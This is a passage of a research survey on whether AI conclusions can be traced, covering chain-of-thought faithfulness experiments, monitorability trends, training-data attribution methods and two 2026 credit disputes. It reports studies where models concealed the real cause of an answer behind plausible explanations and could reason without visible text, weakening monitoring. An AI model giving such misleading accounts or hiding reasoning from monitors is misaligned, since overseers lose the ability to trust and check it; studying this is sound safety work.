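Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that changing the text of a model's reasoning had a very large effect on its answers, which suggests that the answers were not simply settled early. They wrote 50 requests for lists, each with one item that models almost always include, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted an instruction to leave that item out into the model's reasoning, and let the model continue as if it had written the instruction itself.

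The planted sentence gave either an extreme reason that was absurd and hostile, such as that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans, or a mild, plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item, and another language model judged whether the reply disclosed the planted reason. They took 100 samples for every request and condition, for a total of 45,000 lists.

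| Model | Lists with the usual item, nothing planted | With an extreme reason planted | With a plausible reason planted | Replies disclosing the extreme reason | Replies disclosing the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first three columns show that the text can control the answer and that its meaning matters, since a sentence about Einstein removed Einstein in particular. The planted sentence stated a decision ("I should avoid Einstein"), so the experiment shows that models carry out decisions they find in their own reasoning, but not that they follow the steps of an argument as consistently.

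The disclosure rates may be too low because Hao and colleagues asked the follow-up question about all 30,000 lists with a planted sentence, including those that had kept the item. If Einstein is on a list, no reply to a question about why he was left out can truthfully disclose a reason. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of its lists in the plausible condition. If all its disclosures came from those lists, its true rate was about 63% instead of 35%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%, so the finding that models rarely disclose an embarrassing reason still holds.

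The models usually gave some other explanation, such as a wish to represent several fields of science. The real reason was visible in the original chain of thought. This experiment therefore counts more against asking a model to explain itself afterwards than against reading what it wrote at the time. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that follow-up questions help monitors, though OpenAI's monitors gained most when they could also read the new chain of thought behind the reply.

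### Which steps matter

Some steps in a chain of thought may affect the answer while others do not. Quanta Magazine reports on a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, that found that between 30% and 60% of the steps open reasoning models wrote on maths problems had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. Weiyan Shi, who co-wrote the study, warned that chains of thought "may not be linked to the final output".

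The study is very probably *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which uses the same wording. It calls a step *true thinking* if the model follows it to reach its answer and *decorative* if the step has minimal causal impact. To tell them apart, it changes a step slightly, keeping the sentence grammatical and coherent, and checks whether this affects the answer. It does this both with all the earlier steps intact and with all of them altered.

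The second setting covers backup reasons, such as the road sign that also bans the truck. If the bridge system mentions the sign before it works out the limit, raising the written limit to 42.4 tonnes does not change the answer until someone also changes the sentence about the sign.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used the third design and also asked whether a reader could pick out the important steps. They gave three small Qwen3 models 180 maths problems, from school exercises to competition questions, and collected 10 responses to each with the long reasoning mode switched off. They also tested the smallest model with that mode on, using half the problem sets. At every step, they restarted the model 50 times and measured how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that rate by more than 10 percentage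 points and the change lasted.

Few steps were consequential. In the smallest model, the share was 1.8% with its long reasoning mode off and even lower with the mode on. In one long response to a geometry problem, the model wrote two almost interchangeable sentences checking for a mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of its final answer. The second led to a wrong sign in the position of one point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

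The readers in this study were language models. Four of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, rated the importance of every step, and the best scored about one-ninth of what a perfect judge could have achieved given the noise in the measurements. Training judges for the task helped considerably, but mostly on responses with wrong answers. When the stronger judges picked the 0.5% of steps they considered most important, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential in wrong responses, close to the practical maximum of about 61%. In right responses, only 8% to 16% were consequential, against a maximum of about 72%. Wrong responses are probably easier because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

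Du and colleagues also found that longer reasoning and larger models helped mainly by producing more responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step. For the smallest model, the share of such responses rose from 24% to 61% with the long reasoning mode on. Their measurement lets the model write out the rest of its reasoning every time, so it shows that success was predictable, but not that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", as they conclude. A model that has to write out a long multiplication, but does so reliably, is also likely to succeed from the start. Datta tested whether the model needed to write out its reasoning by making it answer immediately, and found that it usually did on maths problems.

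In another experiment, they took 100 accounts of personal conflicts from a collection in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a hint that the writer was not. Agreement with the hint's answer rose from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, even counting steps that mentioned the hint. A response can therefore pass Chen's test by mentioning the hint even if none of its steps measurably affected the answer.

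### Right answers with invalid steps

A chain of thought can also influence the answer without being a sound argument for it. This is hard to study in ordinary text because nobody has a complete list of the steps a correct argument must contain. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a collection of artificial school maths problems. A program generates each problem, so the exact dependencies between its quantities are known.

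In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, the ileum. A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find the number of organs in the marsh. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. The problem also contains an irrelevant sentence about walruses. A checker verifies that each step uses the right earlier quantities and gets the arithmetic right.

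The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch, using only valid solutions to problems that need up to 15 operations, and then tested them on problems that need more.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces whose fault shows only on comparison with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
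| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On the longest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. In about half of those traces, a reader could not find the flaw from the trace alone. Usually, one step in these traces used the wrong quantity.

Some of these faults matter less than others. In the manatee problem, the number of glands and the number of manatees are both 21, so a trace that adds the wrong one still gets the right total but counts as invalid. Multiplying by zero can also cancel an earlier mistake. A strict auditor would still reject such traces, because the same steps would lead to a wrong answer if the numbers were different.

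Puduppully and colleagues trained models on damaged traces. When they paired every problem with the trace from a different problem, the model never wrote a valid trace but still answered 82% of problems within the training range. They call such a trace "pure ritual". But a model trained with no traces scored 88%, so most of these problems could be answered without one, and the irrelevant text, if anything, lowered accuracy slightly.

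Their most surprising result came when they shuffled the tokens in roughly the first tenth of the sentences in each trace, making that part unreadable. The model matched the one trained on clean traces at every level of difficulty. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, it still answered 75% of the 15-operation problems, against 25% for the model without traces. So text that no person could follow still helped the model. This is a small-scale case of the worry that a model might use its written text to reason in ways that don't depend on the meaning people read there.

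The traces also showed how training can make a model appear to plan. Models trained on iGSM normally leave out quantities that the question doesn't need, which earlier researchers took as a sign that the models plan ahead. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that worked out every quantity, the share of 15-operation problems solved without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40%.

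Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the paper's authors, gave Quanta Magazine a possible explanation for such results. He thinks a reasoning model does something closer to retrieving patterns from its training data than to reasoning. In his view, the text it writes helps in the way that mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, and need not describe what is happening in the model. In support, Quanta cites a 2024 New York University experiment in which models could sometimes use strings of dots in place of a readable chain of thought.

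Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this view. He told Quanta that the company's models reason as a person would, and that one critical result about earlier reasoning models came from a training quirk that newer ones don't have. Results from small models trained on artificial problems can't refute him, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extending such results to leading models. But the strongest version of the mumbling theory is hard to reconcile with the Einstein experiment, where the meaning of the planted words determined which name went missing. The evidence better fits a more modest view, that models often use what the words mean but may not use all of them, or use them the way a reader would assume.

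### Do the two sides disagree about the facts?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model reached its answer. About a quarter of the 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers they examined presented the text as a way to interpret the model. They say the text differs from the model's computation because a transformer does many things in parallel, while the text presents one step after another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers along separate paths but described carrying the 1. They recommend treating the text as one source of evidence and testing whether it affects the answer before anyone relies on it in medicine or law.

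METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, took the other side in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers adapted the hint experiments so that a model could get the answer from a hint only by working through a calculation. When models used these hints, the calculation almost always appeared in the text. Even with simpler hints, a careful reader could often tell from the text that the model had used one, although the model never acknowledged that the hint had determined its answer.

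Chen and colleagues found that models disclosed hints less often on harder questions, by 44% for Claude and 32% for R1 relative to the easier set. This is compatible with METR's finding because the two experiments made different things difficult. Chen made the question harder but left the hint as easy to copy as before, which gave the model more reason to take the hint and no more reason to write about it. METR made the hint hard to use. Together, the findings suggest that whether an influence appears in the text depends on how hard the influence is to use rather than how hard the topic is. Du's results are consistent with this, since almost every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one consequential step, and many responses to easy ones contained none.

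Barez and colleagues and METR disagree mostly about what standard the written reasoning should meet. Both accept that models leave out things that influenced them, and that the text sometimes helps produce the answer. Barez and colleagues ask whether the text is an accurate and complete account of what produced the answer, while METR asks whether someone can learn what they need to know from it. METR's standard is close to monitorability, so one revealing sentence can be enough, even among several lines of arithmetic that played no part in producing the answer.

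Traceability requires the stricter standard. Given METR's result, an auditor can still place more trust in long derivations that the model could not have completed any other way. But the result, like the argument from necessity, provides little assurance about decisions that take hardly any computation, such as a biased hiring decision.

One factual question remains between them, which is how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. METR's argument depends on that amount, which is growing.

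### Harder problems without written steps

Researchers measure this ability by giving a model a problem and making it answer immediately. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported that models get better at this as their base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the network after its first and longest stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token:

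perplexity = *e* to the power of the average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that gives every actual token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing uniformly at random among eight options. If its probabilities rise to 1/5, its perplexity falls to 5.

This stage of training aims to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid the side effect while improving their models in the usual way. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish how the two measures move together in their own models, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI's researchers call the ability to reason without text an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder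 as models become more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model it had tested earlier could solve problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. Models can also partly shape what their written reasoning shows.

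A result like this shows what a model *can* do without text. When GPT-6 Astra can write, it may still work through a 40-minute problem on the page, and the text may still guide its answer, but a reader can no longer infer this from the problem's difficulty. In 2025, METR could make a hint hard enough that models had to write out the calculation. GPT-6 Astra might not need to write it out, so the test would need harder hints for every generation of models. Lanham's 2023 observation that larger models relied less on their text on most tasks now looks like an early sign of the same trend.

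### What would settle the question

Results differ so much between tasks that no single experiment can show whether chains of thought produce models' answers in general. A more useful goal is a test that anyone can apply to one kind of decision by one model. It would have to measure how much of an input's influence on the answer passes through the written reasoning and how much bypasses it. Each design described so far changes either the question or the reasoning text. An experiment that changed both, independently of each other, would measure the two shares.

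Take the 30-tonne truck, which the documents allow and the old note forbids. A tester first lets the system write its reasoning without the note, and again with it. The tester then puts the note in the input but makes the system answer from the reasoning it wrote without the note. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Is the note in the input? | Reasoning the system answers from | Chance of "no" |
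|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the note | 5% |
| Yes | Written without the note | 65% |
| Yes | Written with the note | 95% |

The note raises the chance of a refusal by 90 percentage points. Sixty of those points remain when the text stays the same, so two-thirds of the note's influence never passes through anything a reader could see. The other 30 points depend on what the system wrote. If the middle row had shown 5%, all of the influence would have passed through the text, and careful reading would have been enough to find it. This design also avoids a weakness of planting sentences or mistakes, because the system wrote every word of both texts.

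Such a test should use the models that people rely on. Most of the 2026 experiments used small open models because their reasoning is public, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. Quanta Magazine notes that when OpenAI's model solved a well-known geometry problem in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of its chain of thought. Nobody can measure the effect of individual reasoning steps from a summary. Developers could run the tests themselves, or give bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute enough access to do so.

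The tasks would need to be graded in difficulty, from ones the model can do without writing to ones it can't, and to have known dependencies like those in iGSM. If METR's view is right, the share of influence passing through the text will rise steeply once a task exceeds what the model can do unaided. If the share stayed low on those harder tasks, the text would be helping the model in some way that readers don't recognise, as the scrambled traces did.

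Tests of the system's internals could then check individual cases. If the influence appears to pass through the text, an attribution graph for the same answer should show a path through the tokens of the written limit, and suppressing the features at those tokens should change the decision. A practical check would be to give people the chain of thought for one truck and ask them to predict what the system will do with ten others. If they predict no better than people who saw only the documents and the first answer, they have learned nothing from the chain about how the system decides.

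## Can a conclusion be traced to the training data?

Even when a model's written reasoning produces its answer, some steps may have no basis in the input. Suppose the maintenance manual is missing from the bridge system's files, and the system still writes that girder corrosion cuts a rating by 15%. It must have learned that figure in training, perhaps from an engineering standard or a forum post about car bodies. If the trace stops at "learned in training", the reader can't tell which source it came from or judge whether to trust the rule.

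Training data attribution tries to estimate which training examples influenced a given output. Supporters point to methods that search billions of documents or work backwards through an entire training run. Sceptics reply that the estimates are often inaccurate, and that a model usually learns a fact from too many documents for any one of them to matter.

### Influence functions

The direct way to test a training document's influence is to train the model again without it. Nobody can afford to do this for every document, so researchers estimate the result using influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s. It asks how an output would change if training gave one document slightly more weight:

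influence of document *z* on output *f* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

- *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the document, which measures how badly the model predicts its text. ∇*L*(*z*) lists how much that loss would change if each of the model's weights rose slightly. Training tries to lower the loss, hence the minus sign.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table showing how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, shrinks changes that the rest of the data strongly resists and enlarges those it hardly resists.
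- ∇*f* lists how much the output would change if each weight rose slightly. The output might be the log-probability of "15%".

In a model with only two weights, raising the first might lower the document's loss at a rate of 2, and raising the second at a rate of 1. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, emphasising the document raises the weights at rates of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If raising the weights increases the log-probability of "15%" at rates of 1 and 0.2, the document's influence is 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. Giving the document 0.001 of extra weight in training would raise that log-probability by about 0.0009.

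*H* is the hard part for a real model, because a model with 52 billion weights would need a table with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) handles models of that size with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its table with two much smaller ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two tables of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion.

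The study found that influence was concentrated in a small part of the training text, and that in larger models the influential passages had a more abstract connection to the output. Surprisingly, influence fell almost to zero when a passage contained the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and its completion. For example, a document that reads "the capital of Texas is Austin" would have little influence on how a model completes "Austin is the capital of", although it supports that completion as well as it supports completing "the capital of Texas is".

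### How accurate the estimates are

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating *H*⁻¹ and to uncertainty about whether training had converged, which the formula assumes. Their most basic objection is that influence functions are defined to estimate a change in the model's weights, which doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in the model's behavior.

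Later methods have improved on this, but they still trade accuracy against scale. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, does not assume that training has converged. It works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how an output depends on each training example. Its predictions come close to the results of retraining, but the tests used fairly small models, and the method has to replay the run for each output it explains.

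*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google, describes a search through 160 billion tokens of text used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. For a model that size, storing the gradient (the list ∇*L*) for a single example would take about 16 gigabytes, so the method compresses the gradients first. However, Meta trained Llama 3 on nearly a hundred times as much text as this search covered.

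Chang's team also compared their method with a keyword search. Their method was better at finding passages that influenced the model's answer, but the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential passages only made the model more likely to give certain names or kinds of answer. So in training data too, a passage can influence an answer without supporting it, though the team found that influence and support overlapped more in larger models.

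Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, estimate each document's influence on an output in reverse, by testing how training on the output would affect the model's predictions of the document. They adjust one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then measure how the loss on each training example changes. The reversal makes sense because the formula above is symmetrical, so swapping the document and the output gives the same kind of quantity. The method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but Berdoz and colleagues still call finding the most influential data a fundamental open problem.

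Developers may want these methods to do something different. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that people should judge attribution by how well it guides decisions about what to train on next, and that attribution's special contribution is to explain why some data helps. That test is reasonable for a developer, but a method could pass it by identifying useful kinds of text without finding the page behind the 15% figure.

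### Finding matching text

Searching the training data for the model's exact words takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of tokens, which is possible because the Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its OLMo models. The tool finds the longest stretches of an output that appear word for word in the training text, using an index of every position in that text to make the search fast. It then ranks the documents containing those stretches by relevance.

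A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they influenced the output. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, having learned the claim from others that worded it differently. A match also doesn't show that the document supports the claim. The sentence "girder corrosion cuts a bridge's rating by 15%" might appear in an article that quotes it as a common mistake.

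The search also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the true source comes first in the results, ½ when second, and so on. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did better on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable.

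Steerling-8B's search by resemblance could find some of these reworded sources, though it doesn't establish influence either.

### When a thousand documents state the same fact

Even a perfect measure of each document's influence would fail to reveal the grounds for most common knowledge. Suppose *n* training documents state a fact, and the model's chance of stating it correctly is *n* ÷ (*n* + 10). Real models don't follow such a simple formula, but it shows how each additional repetition helps less than the one before.

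| Documents that state the fact | Chance that the model states it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.010% |
| 999 | 99.009% |
| 500 | 98.0% |
| 100 | 90.9% |
| 10 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing all thousand documents lowers the chance by 99 percentage points, but removing any one of them lowers it by only about 0.001 points, so each scores almost zero. This is overdetermination, as with the road sign that also bans the truck, except that each document has 999 backups instead of one.

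Adding up the individual scores misses nearly all of the group's effect, since a thousand scores of 0.001 come to about 1 percentage point. Influence functions have the same problem because they measure the effect of a small change to the existing training set, where each document makes almost no difference.

One solution is to score the group as a whole by removing every document that states the fact and training again. This gives the right answer, 99 points, only if the researcher finds nearly all of these documents. If a search misses 100 of the thousand because they paraphrase the fact or are in another language, the chance falls only to 90.9%, and the group seems to account for 8 points.

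Another solution is the Shapley value, from game theory. A document's Shapley value is the improvement it makes when the documents are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Here the first document added raises the chance by 9.1 points, the second by 7.6 and the last by 0.001. Since every document is equally likely to be in any position, each gets an equal share of the total, about 0.099 points. That is roughly a hundred times its score under simple removal, and the shares add up to the full 99 points. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the idea to training data in 2019. An exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible subset of the documents, so researchers estimate it from a sample, but even that takes far too much computation for a large language model.

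Equal shares can also mislead. Suppose the 15% rule comes from one engineering standard and 999 websites copied it. Each copy helped teach the model the rule, so the equal scores describe the influence correctly. But the copies provide no independent support, and if the standard's publisher has withdrawn it, all thousand documents are out of date. A useful trace would identify the group, its joint influence and the standard as the original source. That requires records of which training documents derive from which, like the *derive* links in an agent's execution provenance.

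### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, two disputes over scientific credit raised the question of training data. In each, researchers had put unpublished work into an AI company's products, and the company then announced that its own model had produced a closely related result.

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately, had spent almost a year on related problems. They used several models, including OpenAI's through its coding tool, Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of a conversation with OpenAI. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on, or had access to, their Codex sessions, which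 contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He writes that when he asked again about training, "I did not get an answer."

Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof involved a fluid driven by a smooth outside force, an approach he believed almost nobody else was pursuing. But he said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data, and that he isn't accusing anyone.

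OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It assigned separate groups of agents to each official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 found the proof. The company states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

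OpenAI later issued a stronger denial, saying that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, according to Live Science and Smithsonian magazine. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project.

OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly. Its Euler result involves no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's did at the time. This is good evidence against copying but weaker evidence against influence, since an idea from one proof can help with another. The similarities between the proofs are only weak evidence of either, because both teams relied heavily on a published strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. The European Mathematical Society (2026) likewise says OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa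 and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites.

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves the model was trained on the private work. But OpenAI says the rumour helped to inspire the effort. Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to make a company spend millions of dollars looking for one.

### The dispute over the CRISPR-like enzymes

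Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reported that some reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, sit next to a long series of repeated DNA in large viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents noticed this during a 21-hour search of DNA databases. Anthropic wrote that its scientists had given only high-level direction.

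Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the same thing and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a story first published by The New York Times. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) adds, from the Times' reporting, that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team, which calls them "jumbotrons", had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on this information.

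Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he has nevertheless decided to stop using Claude.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. Its denial is broader than OpenAI's, which covers two months of one person's prompts. Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many researchers know about these systems, so the Copenhagen team was not the only possible source.

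Anthropic has also published evidence about how Claude noticed the repeats. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual pattern. The paper links this to internal signals in the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This makes independent discovery more plausible, because Claude's general ability to detect repeated DNA would be enough to spot the pattern. But it doesn't show why Claude judged this pattern worth reporting. Training on someone's notes could have affected that judgement without leaving any sign in the transcript.

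### What could separate influence from independent discovery

Unpublished work could have reached either model in several ways, and each calls for different records.

| Possible route | What would show it | OpenAI's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steered the agents towards it | Every prompt and message | A rumour inspired the effort; the agents tried every version of the problem | Only high-level direction |
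| Agents read it during the search | Logs of files and pages opened | They did not see it | The biology team has no access to user transcripts |
| The model trained on it | The training data, with records of where each item came from | At first could not rule it out; later denied it for the previous two months | No training on user transcripts |

Ordinary logs could largely settle the first two rows, and OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. The third row concerns training, which happened before the search began, so no log of the search can settle it.

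An investigator with access to the training data could search it for the private drafts. Finding them would show that they could have influenced the conclusion, but not that they did. Not finding them would be evidence against influence only if the search also covered material derived from the drafts, such as summaries or practice problems based on a user's session. OLMoTrace's method would miss most of this material.

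An investigator without access to the training data could still question a saved copy of the model with its internet access turned off. If the September version of Claude already linked the word "jumbotrons" to reverse transcriptases, that would be strong evidence that it had trained on the team's material, since the nickname was hardly known outside the team. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that it hadn't trained on the material, because a model can learn an idea without the name. Another test is whether the model assigns higher probability to the original drafts than to fresh paraphrases of them, though such tests often fail to detect text that a model trained on only once.

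The best test of influence would be to train versions of the model with and without the disputed material. For Navier–Stokes, it would also have to vary the published papers, since these might have been enough by themselves. Suppose that an investigator asks each version many times for a way to attack the problem, and counts how often it suggests the central idea. These results are invented:

| Published papers in training? | Private drafts in training? | Attempts that suggest the idea |
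|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 57% |
| No | Yes | 55% |
| No | No | 4% |

Removing only the drafts or only the papers makes almost no difference, but removing both almost eliminates the idea, so either source would have been enough. This result would favour OpenAI, because the papers were public and its model would probably have found the idea without the drafts. If the second row had shown 5%, the drafts would have been decisive. An influence function applied only to the full model could give both sources low scores, so it couldn't distinguish this case from one in which neither mattered.

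Asking for the central idea is much cheaper than repeating the whole search. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, which would cost roughly $6.5 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra that Willison used. Twenty full attempts with each of the four versions would cost about $520 million, not counting the training. The investigator could also save money by repeating only the last stages of training, provided that any user data entered during those stages. In either case, the agents' cached copy of the internet would have to exclude the papers too. Otherwise, the agents could look the papers up.

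### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence about attribution methods would come from models whose training data is public. Researchers could invent a set of facts, put each into a known number of documents (such as one, ten or a thousand) and train a model on them. Each method would then have to find the documents behind the model's answers and predict how it would answer without them. Retraining the model without those documents would show whether the prediction was right. Some documents should only paraphrase a fact, and others should use the same words to deny it, so that a method couldn't succeed by matching text. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution on large language models, should make such comparisons easier to run.

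Tracing methods will probably work best on facts that appear in only a few documents. Readers also most need a source for these facts, since they can't easily check them elsewhere. For facts that appear in thousands of documents, the methods may be able to identify a group of relevant ones. A model's command of English or arithmetic draws on so much of its training data that a list of sources would be useless.

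Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the training data for its commercial models, so outsiders can't verify what either company says about user data. Publishing all of it would expose the private drafts that the researchers wanted to protect. The researchers could instead give their drafts to an independent auditor, who would search the data in confidence and report only whether it contained the drafts or anything derived from them.

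This would work only if the developer had kept saved copies of the model and records of the exact data used at each stage of training and where each item came from. De-identification makes this harder. It protects users by removing the link between a piece of text and the person who wrote it, but an auditor needs that link to establish whose work the model learned from. The developer could keep the link in a sealed record that only the auditor can open. Or it could exclude user data from training, and the auditor would only have to confirm that none was there.

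## What traceability costs, and whether checking answers is enough

Tracing a conclusion through documents, written reasoning, model internals and training data takes time and computing power at every stage. Designing a system to be easier to trace may also make it weaker or slower. Sceptics doubt that traceability is worth these drawbacks, arguing that if someone can check the answer, it hardly matters how the system reached it.

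### The case for checking only the answer

People often can't trace their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people gave wrong accounts of what had influenced them. In one, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

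They also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to reach at once. One solution is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Many people thought of this soon after Maier brushed against a cord and set it moving, but most didn't mention the hint when he asked how they got the idea. Anyone could see that they had tied the cords together, even though their explanations were unreliable.

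Kambhampati's group applies a similar argument to language models. It thinks their written reasoning can be useful without meaning anything to a reader. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, cite earlier experiments in which models could perform better after training on incorrect reasoning paired with right answers. They recommend using the written reasoning only to improve performance, and writing a separate explanation for the user. That explanation could show that the answer has support, but it wouldn't show what influenced the answer.

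The sceptics' best examples are problems whose answers take far less work to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes many attempts by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer within a minute, and a record of the search would add nothing. A program can also check a formal proof without reading the reasoning that led to it.

The comparison with people supports only part of this case. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a reason to distrust explanations, but organisations that distrust explanations keep records, such as hospital charts and laboratory notebooks, as well as checking results. We also trust a radiologist who can't explain a judgement partly because of a track record built up over years. But a developer may replace a model within months, and every copy of the new one has the same faults.

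### What readable reasoning costs

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether the reasoning that helps models most is also the easiest for people to follow. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. Every training example had a right answer and one of four kinds of reasoning: full traces from DeepSeek-R1, short summaries of those traces, explanations of them written afterwards, or correct traces that a program produced by extracting the relevant facts. They then had 100 people each rate one kind.

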